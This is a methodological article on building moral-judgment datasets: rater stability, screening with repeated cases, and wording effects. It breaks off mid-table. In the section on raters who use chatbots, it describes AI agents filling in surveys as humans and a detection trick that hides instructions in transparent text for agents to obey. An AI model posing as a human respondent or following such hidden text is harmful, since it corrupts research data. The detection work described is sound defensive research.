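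In the least stable group, the error rate rose as participants moved further from the session used for training. The rise was statistically clear for three of the four training sessions tested. Random wavering would have kept the error rate constant, so the rise suggests that some people were changing how they decided, though tiredness could produce a similar trend.

### Dilemmas judged a week apart

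Kidney allocation is an unusual task. Moral psychologists often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six such dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). They changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

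The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, but many of those changes were small. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most weren't slight shifts around the middle. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

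These reversals were spread across many participants. 46% of people never switched sides, 33% switched on exactly one dilemma, and only about 5% switched on three or more. Removing a few erratic raters therefore wouldn't eliminate the reversals.

The instability also doesn't seem limited to stories about killing one person to save five. Earlier studies of moral interviews and questionnaires found correlations of 0.44 to 0.82 between repeated measurements. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas directly with two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. There is less evidence about ordinary cases like Dana's, where the stakes are low and the details are familiar.

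### Telling ambiguity from subjectivity

Since rewriting a case can cure ambiguity but not a difference in values, a dataset builder needs to know which one lies behind a disagreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed using agreement and stability together to distinguish the two:

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | subjective: people hold different views | straightforward |
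| Low stability | ambiguous, difficult or poorly labeled | systematic errors, or a change in values across the population |

The test of the scheme used 50 texts with high disagreement from each of four datasets. Raters judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to something. Sixteen people completed all four tasks and repeated them two weeks later. Their answers matched their own earlier ones 74% of the time and other people's 67% of the time.

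Two researchers then read the texts and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the scheme worked, the subjective texts should have had higher stability than the ambiguous ones. But the researchers' labels had no significant relationship with stability or agreement.

The result doesn't support the scheme, but the test was too weak to show that it is false. The two researchers often disagreed about which texts were ambiguous, and on one task they agreed barely more than they would have by chance. With only 16 raters, the stability estimate for each text also has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so many texts were probably put in the wrong category.

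The scheme has a more serious problem with moral cases, because it puts hard choices in the same category as ambiguous ones. In the kidney studies, the patients' profiles were short lists of facts with little room for misreading, yet people wavered when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. A person can understand a case perfectly and still find it hard to decide, so low stability alone doesn't justify rewriting the case.

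On the offensive-language task, raters contradicted themselves 26% of the time and each other 32% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of the variation that comes from individuals changing their answers, which is about 80%. For the 53–47 kidney pair, the share is about 40%. Dataset builders could estimate how much of a split reflects differences between people by asking a sample of raters again.

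### How long to wait

Memory can make people's judgments look more stable than they are. If Priya judges Dana's case twice within ten minutes, she may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. After a year, her values may have changed. The ideal gap is long enough for her to forget her answer but too short for her outlook to change, and researchers don't know how long that is for moral cases.

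*Consistency is Key* reviewed research on language processing and found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000, that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Among those where the gap between askings could be worked out, most repeated the questions within the same session, and the others waited from a few minutes to a year. Two of the papers, neither of which involved moral judgments, compared different gaps, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, raters became less consistent as the gap grew.

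In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each a narrative function, then do it again between five weeks and ten months later. The reader's agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.17–0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task involved one person and seven undefined categories, so the results provide little evidence about moral verdicts.

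Changing a case's surface details can reduce the effect of memory when less time passes between the two versions. The kidney researchers reordered features, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed names. These changes have to leave the moral question the same. If Dana becomes a wealthy banker in the second version, a person may answer differently without being inconsistent.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested hate-speech labels in English and German because earlier research suggested that people judge differently in a second language. They expected raters to be less stable when the language changed, but didn't find this. Raters were, however, much less stable overall than dataset builders usually assume.

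Waiting between rounds also loses participants. In the two-week study of language labels, 30 people began the first task and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks. People who return may be more conscientious than those who drop out, in which case published figures overstate how stable ordinary raters' answers are.

### Ten answers from one person, or one from each of ten

Asking someone again removes some of the noise in their answers, but it leaves their personal leaning untouched. Suppose the target is the average answer in a population, and raters give numerical ratings. A single rating can miss that average for two reasons: the rater may be stricter or more lenient than most people, or may happen to answer differently that day. Let the variance between people be 0.6 and the variance between occasions be 0.4. If m randomly chosen people each answer k times, the error variance of their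 average is

0.6/m + 0.4/(mk).

| Answers collected | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 from one person | 1.00 |
| 10 from one person | 0.64 |
| unlimited answers from one person | 0.60 |
| 1 from each of 2 people | 0.50 |
| 2 from each of 5 people | 0.16 |
| 1 from each of 10 people | 0.10 |

Asking Priya ten times reduces the daily noise in her answers to 0.04, but leaves all of the 0.6 that comes from how she differs from other people. Asking ten people once each reduces both. If people differ at all, spreading a fixed number of answers over more people always gives a smaller error. The cost of recruiting raters rarely changes this, because a rater who has already signed up can judge a different case instead of repeating this one.

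The variances in the example are invented, but they're close to what the 53–47 kidney pair implies. They give two answers from the same person a correlation of 0.6. By the formula for shared errors, ten such answers count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 answers from different people. The limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many times we ask. With the correlation of 0.66 in the sacrificial dilemmas, the limit is about 1.5. It is higher when each person's answers vary a lot but people have similar leanings. On the offensive-language task, it is about five answers from different people, though that estimate is rough because there were only 16 raters.

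Neither approach removes errors that everyone shares, such as a common misreading of Dana's case.

### Research on guessing twice

Psychologists have tested the benefit of asking people again, using questions with known numerical answers. In a 2008 experiment, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the mean squared error by about 8% compared with the first guess. For people who guessed again three weeks later, the reduction was about 18%.

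*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. Averaging the two guesses helped in both groups, but the evidence that waiting increased the benefit was mixed. The improvement over the first guess was almost the same size in both groups, while the improvement over the second guess was larger after the delay.

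Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from a casino promotion. People guessed the number of objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guess each year won €100,000. The variance between people was about twice the variance within a person. After the researchers removed the effects of learning, they found that the average of an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of 1.5 guesses from different people.

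Delay seemed to help in this competition. The correlation between a person's first two guesses fell from over 0.8 when both were made together to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart, and the benefit of averaging rose from 16–18% to about 30%. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Although the gaps between guesses were typically more than six days, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that averaging endless guesses from one person would help only as much as averaging single guesses from about 1.9 to 2.5 people, even including the benefit of learning.

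Repeating a question many times in succession works less well. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, asked people for five guesses in a row on questions such as the population density of Switzerland. They estimated that averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.28 people, and on some questions repeated guessing brought no benefit. The guesses didn't behave like independent draws from a stable range of opinions. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people may convince themselves that their first guess was right or make wilder guesses as they go on.

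These experiments fit the simple model of personal leanings and daily noise, but they don't show that averaging improves moral accuracy. A count of objects has a known answer, so researchers can measure how much averaging helps. Averaging Priya's verdicts gives a better estimate of how she tends to judge Dana, but that estimate may not be closer to the correct verdict.

### Modelling one person's values

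Sometimes a developer wants Priya's own view, as in Boerstler and colleagues' example of a decision aid tuned to its user's moral preferences. Other people's answers are then poor substitutes, because they miss whatever is distinctive about her. With the same variances as before, one answer from Priya has an error variance of 0.40 as an estimate of her own average, and the average of ten of her answers has 0.04. The average of ten other people's answers has 0.70.

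Keswani and colleagues found something similar. GPT-2, trained on everyone's choices, had a higher error rate in every group of participants than the networks each trained on one person's choices. The models also differed in design, so the difference in error rates may not be due to the training data.

A few repeats are often enough to identify someone's usual answer. If Priya gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her answers are independent, the majority of three will match it about 95% of the time. If she gives it only 60% of the time, the majority will match it just 65% of the time. This is a problem because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, a model learns most about where a person draws the line from the difficult cases.

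Asking again won't produce a firm preference if the person doesn't have one. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving could pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their views. Boerstler and colleagues therefore recommend modelling indifference. A tool that treats every choice as a preference would infer a reason to favour one patient where the person saw none, and the decision still matters to the patients.

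### When someone changes their mind

Averaging Priya's answers makes sense when they vary around a settled view. If she changed her mind on reflection, a 50–50 label describes neither her old view nor her new one, and the label should normally be her later answer.

Most changes in the sacrificial dilemmas don't appear to have been considered changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third round and reasoned that a considered change should last. But people who had switched sides between the first two rounds were more likely to switch again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any dilemma, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking weren't more likely to switch either.

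This evidence isn't conclusive, because people often misjudge why they changed an answer, and a reasoned change can be followed by another. Still, the latest answer isn't necessarily the wiser one.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong go further, arguing that two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be correct, so if we can't tell independently which is right, we have no grounds for trusting either. This is a fair objection to using a single unstable answer as evidence of moral truth. It has less force when we want to know Priya's own view, because if she says "not wrong" nine times out of ten, that's good evidence of what she thinks.

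Choices alone may not show why someone's judgments changed. In Keswani and colleagues' experiment, the more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the one they considered most important. Their later answers are better than their earlier ones if they had worked out what mattered to them, but worse if they had grown tired and started ignoring information. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest showing participants where their answers conflict.

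For Priya, this could mean showing her both verdicts and asking which one she now endorses and why. If she says that on Monday she hadn't realized how long the walk back to the shop was, that would be a good reason to use the later answer. If she says she could go either way, the label should record a near-tie.

Stated reasons need checking too, because the participants with the most stable answers reported relying on more features than their choices suggested. Asking Priya to judge a few related cases would help. If the walk changed her mind, she should be harsher on someone who notices the extra ten dollars while still at the till.

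Individual changes of mind matter less when the goal is to measure a population's judgment, because switches in opposite directions cancel out, but they do matter when many people switch in the same direction. *Consistency is Key* mentions #MeToo and Black Lives Matter as movements that may have shifted values across a population. Labels collected before such a shift would still describe what people thought at the time, so a dataset needs to include the date of each answer.

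## Repeated cases as a test of raters

Raters who click without reading contradict themselves on repeated cases far more often than raters who think about their answers. Dataset builders can therefore repeat some cases and drop anyone whose two answers differ too often. The test needs no answer key, so a person with unusual moral views can pass it as easily as anyone else. Whether it works this way in practice depends mostly on which cases the builders repeat.

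### How repetition differs from other checks

An attention check gives the rater the answer to select, for example "select 'disagree' for this question". A rater can pass by reading one sentence, without making a moral judgment, so passing shows little about how carefully they read the actual cases.

A known-answer question looks like an ordinary case, but the builder has decided the right verdict in advance. The kidney studies used attention checks that were similar to known-answer questions. In two of the 60 choices per session, Boerstler and colleagues included a patient who would lose years of life by getting the kidney, and they discarded the whole session if a participant failed either check. Keswani and colleagues used similar checks in their larger experiment to exclude 183 of 1,410 participants.

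Few moral questions have answers safe enough to test raters against. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) describes a project in which at least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on questions with known answers, and anyone who failed more than a set share of these, such as 20%, was excluded. The questions also gave raters feedback on what the project expected of them. Such feedback may be useful for judging arguments, but in a moral dataset it would teach raters the dataset builder's ethics. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020), which collected opinions on image quality, avoided test questions because they might bias raters towards the researchers' expectations.

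If a builder decides that Dana did wrong and uses her case as a known-answer question, Tom fails for disagreeing. Repeating her case instead would let Tom pass by saying "not wrong" both times.

Many projects combine these methods. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) added two known-answer recordings and one repeated recording to each set. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting datasets, gives an example design with one attention check, two repeats and two known-answer items in each batch of 40 tweets. If a rater fails two of the five checks, the batch is removed. If every check had two options, a rater guessing at random would fail at least two of them 81% of the time.

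### Building the test

The repeated cases should be ones that careful people find easy. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, patient A would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain five years, had no dependents and had waited three. B could work a few more hours a week, but over 99% of answers favoured A.

Builders should find easy cases by running a pilot, because guesses about difficulty are often wrong. Research on political choices raises some doubt about whether easy cases are common. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published studies in which people chose between two profiles, such as two immigrants or two housing developments. When people saw the first pair again a few minutes later, they picked the same profile only 77% of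 the time on average, and this hardly depended on what the profiles contained. But the profiles were random combinations of features, so few pairs were as one-sided as the easy kidney pairs, which researchers designed to be that way.

When a case offers two options, the builder should swap their sides the second time, so that someone who always clicks on the left fails every repeat instead of getting a perfect score. Shuffling the order of the features also makes the case harder to recognise.

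A yes/no case like Dana's has no sides to swap, so a rater who answers "wrong" to everything will pass the repeat test. One remedy is to check the distribution of each rater's answers. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, lists five workers excluded for favouring one option, which made up 65–72% of their answers. Excluding raters at that level would be far too strict for a moral dataset in which 80% of the cases describe harmless behaviour, since a careful rater would often answer "not wrong". A safer method is to repeat some clearly wrong and some clearly harmless cases and check whether the rater ever answers the two kinds differently, although this brings back a little of the known-answer method.

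The gap between showings can be short because memory, which distorts measurements of stability, does much less harm in screening. A rater who never read the case has nothing to remember, and a careful rater who remembers their answer passes. Clayton and colleagues put only four other choices between the two showings, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeat. However, they didn't ask most respondents about it, and the choices were tables of features that look much alike. Dana's supermarket trip is more memorable, so it would make sense to change her name and leave a few dozen cases between showings.

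### Six repeated cases

Suppose a session has 60 questions, and six of them repeat easy cases. The builder excludes any rater who answers more than one of these cases differently the second time.

A random clicker has a 50% chance of a mismatch on each repeated case. The chance of no mismatches is 1/64, and the chance of exactly one is 6/64, so the rule excludes 57 of every 64 random clickers, or 89%.

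Let s be the probability that a careful rater gives their usual answer. Two independent answers then differ with probability 2s(1 − s). On the easy kidney pairs, s was about 99%, which gives a 2% chance of a mismatch, and on the contested pairs it was about 86%, which gives 24%. The table applies these figures to several rules.

| Repeated cases | Who is excluded | Random clicker | Careful rater, easy cases | Careful rater, contested cases |
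|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | anyone with a mismatch | 88% | 6% | 56% |
| 6 | anyone with a mismatch | 98% | 11% | 81% |
| 6 | more than one mismatch | 89% | 0.6% | 44% |
| 6 | more than two mismatches | 66% | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 10 | more than two mismatches | 95% | 0.1% | 45% |

The choice of cases matters more than the threshold. Imagine 1,000 raters, of whom 200 click at random. If the builder repeats six easy cases and allows one mismatch, the test excludes about 178 clickers and four or five careful raters. With six contested cases, it excludes the same number of clickers but also about 355 careful raters, who make up two thirds of everyone excluded. Mixing three easy cases with three contested ones still excludes 17% of careful raters. Builders should therefore use easy cases to screen raters. They can also repeat contested cases to measure how much individuals waver, but those mismatches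 shouldn't count towards exclusion.

The test is worse at detecting people who read only some of the questions. Someone who guesses on 60% of questions and reads the rest carefully has a 42% chance of a mismatch on each easy case, and the rule excludes them 80% of the time. It excludes someone who guesses on 20% of questions only 30% of the time.

### Crude rules and hard choices

A rater can be consistent without being careful. For example, a rater who always gives the kidney to the patient with fewer past crimes, ignoring everything else, will pass any number of repeats. People who weigh fewer features tend to answer more consistently, so a consistency test favours raters who use simple rules.

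The test can't show whether a rater follows such a rule out of laziness or principle. One rater may believe that only years of life gained should matter, while another may look only at that line to save time, and both will give the same answers. The builder could write a case where the rule gives an absurd result, but calling the result absurd is itself a moral judgment, and the case becomes a known-answer question. Asking raters to explain a few of their choices is a better way to learn whether they have a reason for the rule.

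Conversely, a thoughtful rater who is torn can look unreliable. In Keswani and colleagues' data, 55 people gave unstable answers to the repeated pairs even though statistical models of their choices changed little between sessions. They kept weighing many features in roughly the same way, but their close choices fell on different sides. Another 153 people were unstable by both measures and answered faster than the first group. Screening raters for consistency on contested pairs would treat the two groups alike. Response times could help separate them, but a slow answer may only mean that the rater stepped away.

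### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters paste questions into a chatbot and copy its answer. Estimates of their share range from almost none to most, partly because researchers count different things and partly because recruitment platforms differ widely.

The most direct evidence on how often online workers use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also took studies on Prolific, a recruitment platform, and matched them with records of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used it in this way at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The histories didn't cover other chatbots, so these workers' true rate of AI use may be higher. However,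 people who use ChatGPT less than weekly presumably rely on it less.

Rates are much higher on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents, programs that complete a whole survey unaided. They used five tests that only 2.4% of people failed when taking the survey in person. At least one test was failed by 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated that under 10% of people on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk used AI for at least one written answer. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but earlier datasets still contain its workers' answers. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that his company compared ten platforms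 and found agents in at most 1% of responses on all of them except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in that result because it sells access to participants, but Sehgal and colleagues' independent figures also suggest that the problem on Prolific is small for now.

Multiple-choice questions don't prevent people from using AI to answer. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved help with something subjective, such as an attitude or preference.

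Repeated cases are a poor defence against raters who paste in a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot will usually give the same verdict on an easy case twice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared open-ended writing by models released from 2024 to 2026 and found that newer models repeat themselves more. They didn't test moral verdicts, but if the pattern carries over, a screen that repeats contested cases would pass raters who paste and exclude those who are torn. Chatbots also pass ordinary attention checks easily. Pasted answers share errors too, so if three of five raters paste the same model's verdict, it becomes the majority label even when it is wrong.

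The methods that do work look at how people answer. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test flagged text that appeared unusually fast or with too few keystrokes. Another hid an instruction in transparent text, which a person can't see but an agent reads and may obey. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. These tests may still miss a person who reads a chatbot's verdict and selects that answer themselves. A moral dataset that collects only yes/no answers has no typing to measure, so its builders could ask for a typed reason on a few cases.

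Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, and so is writing style. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, far more than the share who seem to use AI there. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers. Most of the 44 who had seen AI-written answers relied on an AI-like style to recognise them, which can penalise honest workers. Because a few people account for most of the AI-assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across many studies, where a pattern is easier to see than in a single batch.

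### Whether screening pays

Suppose 20% of raters click at random and the other 80% have an accuracy of 0.8. The average accuracy is then 0.74. Screening with six easy cases reduces the clickers to less than 3% of the remaining raters and raises the average to about 0.79.

Testing raters with repeated cases leaves fewer usable answers, because six of the 60 questions are repeats and excluding people removes 18% of the remaining answers. If the builder still pays everyone, which seems fair when some exclusions are mistakes, 100 paid questions leave about 74 usable answers.

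In this example the screening is worth it. Five screened answers per case cost slightly less than seven unscreened ones, and by the majority formula they give the right label 94% of the time instead of 92%. If only 5% of raters click at random, the two options are about equal. Screening may cost more than this if the dataset didn't already need the easy cases, because their first showings don't teach a model much. But a builder who keeps the same raters for weeks can screen them thoroughly once and then add only an occasional repeat.

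Screening is more valuable for soft labels because collecting more answers doesn't remove the noise from raters who click at random. If a fifth of raters did so, a 90–10 split would become an expected 82–18, and screening would bring it back to about 89–11.

Filters used in practice can remove far more data than this. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) filtered its raters and cut 1,149,144 judgments of clothing images to 480,412, a loss of 58%. The filters removed people who failed any of five known-answer tasks, gave the same response more than 80% of the time or disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. After a further filter removed sets of questions with low agreement, average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of that rise probably came from removing careless people, but discarding dissenters and disputed questions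 raises agreement even when every answer is careful.

### Excluding, down-weighting or correcting

Exclusion drops the answers of someone with two mismatches but gives full weight to those of someone with one. A builder can instead estimate the probability that each person is a clicker and give less weight to the answers of likely clickers. If 20% of people are clickers and there are six easy cases, Bayes' rule puts this probability at 0.4% for a person with no mismatches, 18% for one mismatch and 92% for two. Under the log-odds formula for raters of known accuracy, their votes would get weights of about 1.4, 1.1 and 0.1. The weight for two mismatches is so close to zero that down-weighting and exclusion give nearly the same labels, and exclusion is simpler.

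When the repeated cases are contested, a person with two mismatches has only a 17% chance of being a clicker. Their vote should count for about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for someone with no mismatches. If contested cases are the only repeats, down-weighting is clearly better, because a careful person keeps most of their influence. Either way, the weight depends on whether raters agree with themselves, so Tom doesn't lose influence by disagreeing with everyone else.

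Clayton and colleagues suggest a way to keep everyone. They assume that each person has a preference but gives the opposite answer with probability τ. Two answers match if both are right or both are reversed, so the matching rate is

1 − 2τ(1 − τ).

A rate of 75% gives τ of about 0.15. If a share x of the answers say "wrong", the estimated share of people who believe it is

(x − τ) / (1 − 2τ).

The correction turns an observed 60% into about 64%. It is useful when the target is a population's majority or its spread of verdicts, and it doesn't require choosing which raters to remove. But it assumes that everyone has a definite preference. If 100 people were all completely torn, half of their answers would match, τ would be 0.5 and the formula would divide by zero. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can't make a label based on three or four answers reliable.

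### Whose moral views exclusion removes

Clayton and colleagues found that younger, non-white and male respondents were often less likely to repeat their choices. In their experiment on choosing between news articles, people aged 18 to 24 made the same choice about 63–66% of the time, compared with 86–87% for people aged 55 and over.

If moral cases produced the same gap and everyone matched their group's average, a rule allowing one mismatch in six repeats would exclude about 69% of the younger people and 19% of the older ones. A panel that started with equal numbers of both would become only 28% young. Some of the excluded people would be careless, but the labels would no longer represent the population the builder meant to sample. Using easy cases should shrink the gap but may not close it. Builders can report exclusion rates by group and, if they know the population's makeup, give more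 weight to the remaining members of a depleted group. Weighting works only if those members hold similar views to those excluded.

Even screening for AI use can remove people who hold a particular moral view. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, excluding those who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average for people tested in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the excluded responses had inflated the ratings. That is probably right for answers that an agent wrote on its own. But people who think it's fine to use AI on surveys are also more likely to do it, so some of the excluded ratings may have been sincere. To estimate how common that view is,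 a builder would need to ask in a setting where nobody can use a chatbot.

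## Asking in several wordings and on several scales

Even ten careful answers to a case can be biased if all ten people read the same question. If its wording makes people judge Dana more harshly than they otherwise would, all ten answers will be too harsh, and so will their average. Asking about the case in several formats can reveal this bias, and combining the answers partly cancels distortions that differ between formats.

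### What a builder can vary

The description of an act affects how people judge it, even when the facts stay the same. "Dana keeps the money" and "Dana pockets the shop's money" report the same event, but the second sounds worse. Nebrija's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* describes this effect in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. People were more likely to reject the sacrifice when the question used an emotionally charged verb ("Would you kill the man?") than when it used a neutral one ("Would you push the man off the bridge?"), but only if they answered in their first language.

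The builder also has to choose a verdict word. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts moral judgments into evaluations such as "bad", norm judgments such as "permissible" or "should", judgments that an act was wrong, and judgments of blame. People mostly use norm words to guide a choice that someone has yet to make ("Should Dana take the money back?"). They call an act wrong after someone has done it on purpose ("Was it wrong of Dana to keep the money?"). When they assign blame, they also consider the outcome and whether the person could have prevented it.

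A yes/no question forces people to put mild and severe wrongs in the same category. A scale from 1 to 7 lets people separate them, but people use the numbers differently, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that finer scales produce more variation between raters than binary labels. Asking which of two acts is worse avoids the numbers, but the answer doesn't show whether either act is wrong.

Some moral words are poorly suited to graded scales. Malle counted phrases in a large collection of American English and found that "bad" appears 216 times as often in graded phrases, such as "how bad", as in all-or-nothing ones. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. People who answer "How permissible was it, from 1 to 7?" are therefore grading something they often treat as yes or no.

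### How large the effects are

Malle describes an experiment in which people judged whether to switch a runaway trolley onto another track, saving several people but letting one die. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. Others learned what the protagonist had decided and judged whether the decision was morally wrong, and 49% said that switching was. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", only about 35% should have called switching wrong. If the two groups held similar views, at least 14% of people must consider switching both permissible and wrong, because 65% and 49% add up to 114%. However, the permissibility question came before the decision and the wrongness question after it, so the difference in wording may not explain the whole gap.

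Malle also reviews studies that found hardly any difference between verdict words. In one, 740 people rated fifteen acts on a nine-point scale, and each person used only one adjective. The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The order of the cases mattered more. Average ratings of three trolley cases differed by over a point depending on which one people saw first.

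Even the layout of a question can change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language. The versions used the same definitions and the same pool of 3,000 tweets, and differed only in how the questions were arranged. When both questions shared a screen, raters marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. When the questions had separate screens, raters marked 54–59% as offensive and 28–34% as hate speech, depending on the order.

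Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. The standard deviation across the five versions was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, whereas the sampling error for 3,000 tweets is under one point. A researcher who had used only one version would have seen the sampling error but not the variation between versions.

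*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people rate chatbot replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, pick the better of two replies or call them equal. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in about 59% of 500 comparisons.

The 59% figure overstates the conflict between the formats. In 45% of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Raters also disagreed within a single format, so some of the 59% would have appeared even if Bansal and colleagues had asked the same question twice. When choosing between replies, a fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one of them called a tie.

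### Why more raters can't remove a shared distortion

Suppose raters score many cases for wrongness, and the builder wants the average score each case would get over all sensible ways of asking. Three things make the scores vary:

- The cases really differ in how wrong people find them, with a variance of 1.0.
- Each format makes some cases look worse and others better than they do in other formats. This case-by-format variance is 0.3.
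- Raters differ from one another and from day to day, which adds 1.2.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in the final labels that comes from real differences between cases. If each case gets n answers from different people, spread evenly over f formats, it is

1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3/f + 1.2/n).

Adding raters shrinks only the last term, because everyone who sees the same format shares its distortion.

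| Raters per case | One format | Two formats | Five formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| unlimited | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Eight people split between two formats do as well as an unlimited number in one format. This is the earlier problem of correlated errors. Here the shared format causes the correlation, and r = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

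The idea comes from psychological testing. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measurement. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method. Lee Cronbach and colleagues later developed generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among sources such as people, occasions and question forms, then predicts how much each kind of repetition would improve reliability. The formula above is a simple application of this theory.

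The benefit depends on the formats having different distortions. Ratings of "wrong" and "immoral" on the same seven-point scale probably share most of their distortions. If the distortions of two formats correlate at 0.5, ten raters reach a reliability of 0.74 rather than 0.79. Using several wordings doesn't reduce the error from misreadings that occur in all of them.

The formula also leaves out any shift that affects every case equally. If one format makes all ratings a point harsher, the ranking of the cases stays the same and reliability doesn't fall. But the shift can change many labels if the builder then labels everything above 4 as "wrong".

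### Measuring the distortion

The variances in the example are invented, so a builder would need a pilot to estimate the real ones. Repeating the same question isn't enough. Reiter and colleagues also found this with language models, whose labels matched closely across repeats of one design but less closely between designs. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) propose repeating data collections under similar or different conditions to see how stable the results are. A builder needs both kinds of repeat to isolate the effect of format.

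For example, two groups of five raters could judge 200 cases in one format while a third group of five judged them in another. With the variances above, average scores would correlate at about 0.84 between the two same-format groups and at about 0.65 between groups using different formats. Both comparisons are between different groups of people, so the gap reflects the distortion. This pilot would take 3,000 answers and estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.05, enough to tell a large effect from a negligible one.

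Kern and colleagues' data allow only a rough version of this comparison. They took the most common of three answers to each tweet in each version and compared the results across versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the single-screen version agreed with the others at 0.63–0.66 on offensive language, while the others agreed among themselves at 0.70–0.74. Ordinary disagreement between raters lowers all of these figures, so the difference between the two ranges is a better indication of how much the single screen changed people's answers than the lower range alone.

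### Rotating formats or asking each person twice

In a rotation, each person judges a case only once, but different people judge it in different formats. With three formats, a builder could divide both the raters and the cases into three groups:

| | Cases 1–100 | Cases 101–200 | Cases 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater group 1 | Was it wrong? (yes / no) | How wrong was it? (1–7) | How acceptable was it? (1–7) |
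| Rater group 2 | How wrong was it? (1–7) | How acceptable was it? (1–7) | Was it wrong? (yes / no) |
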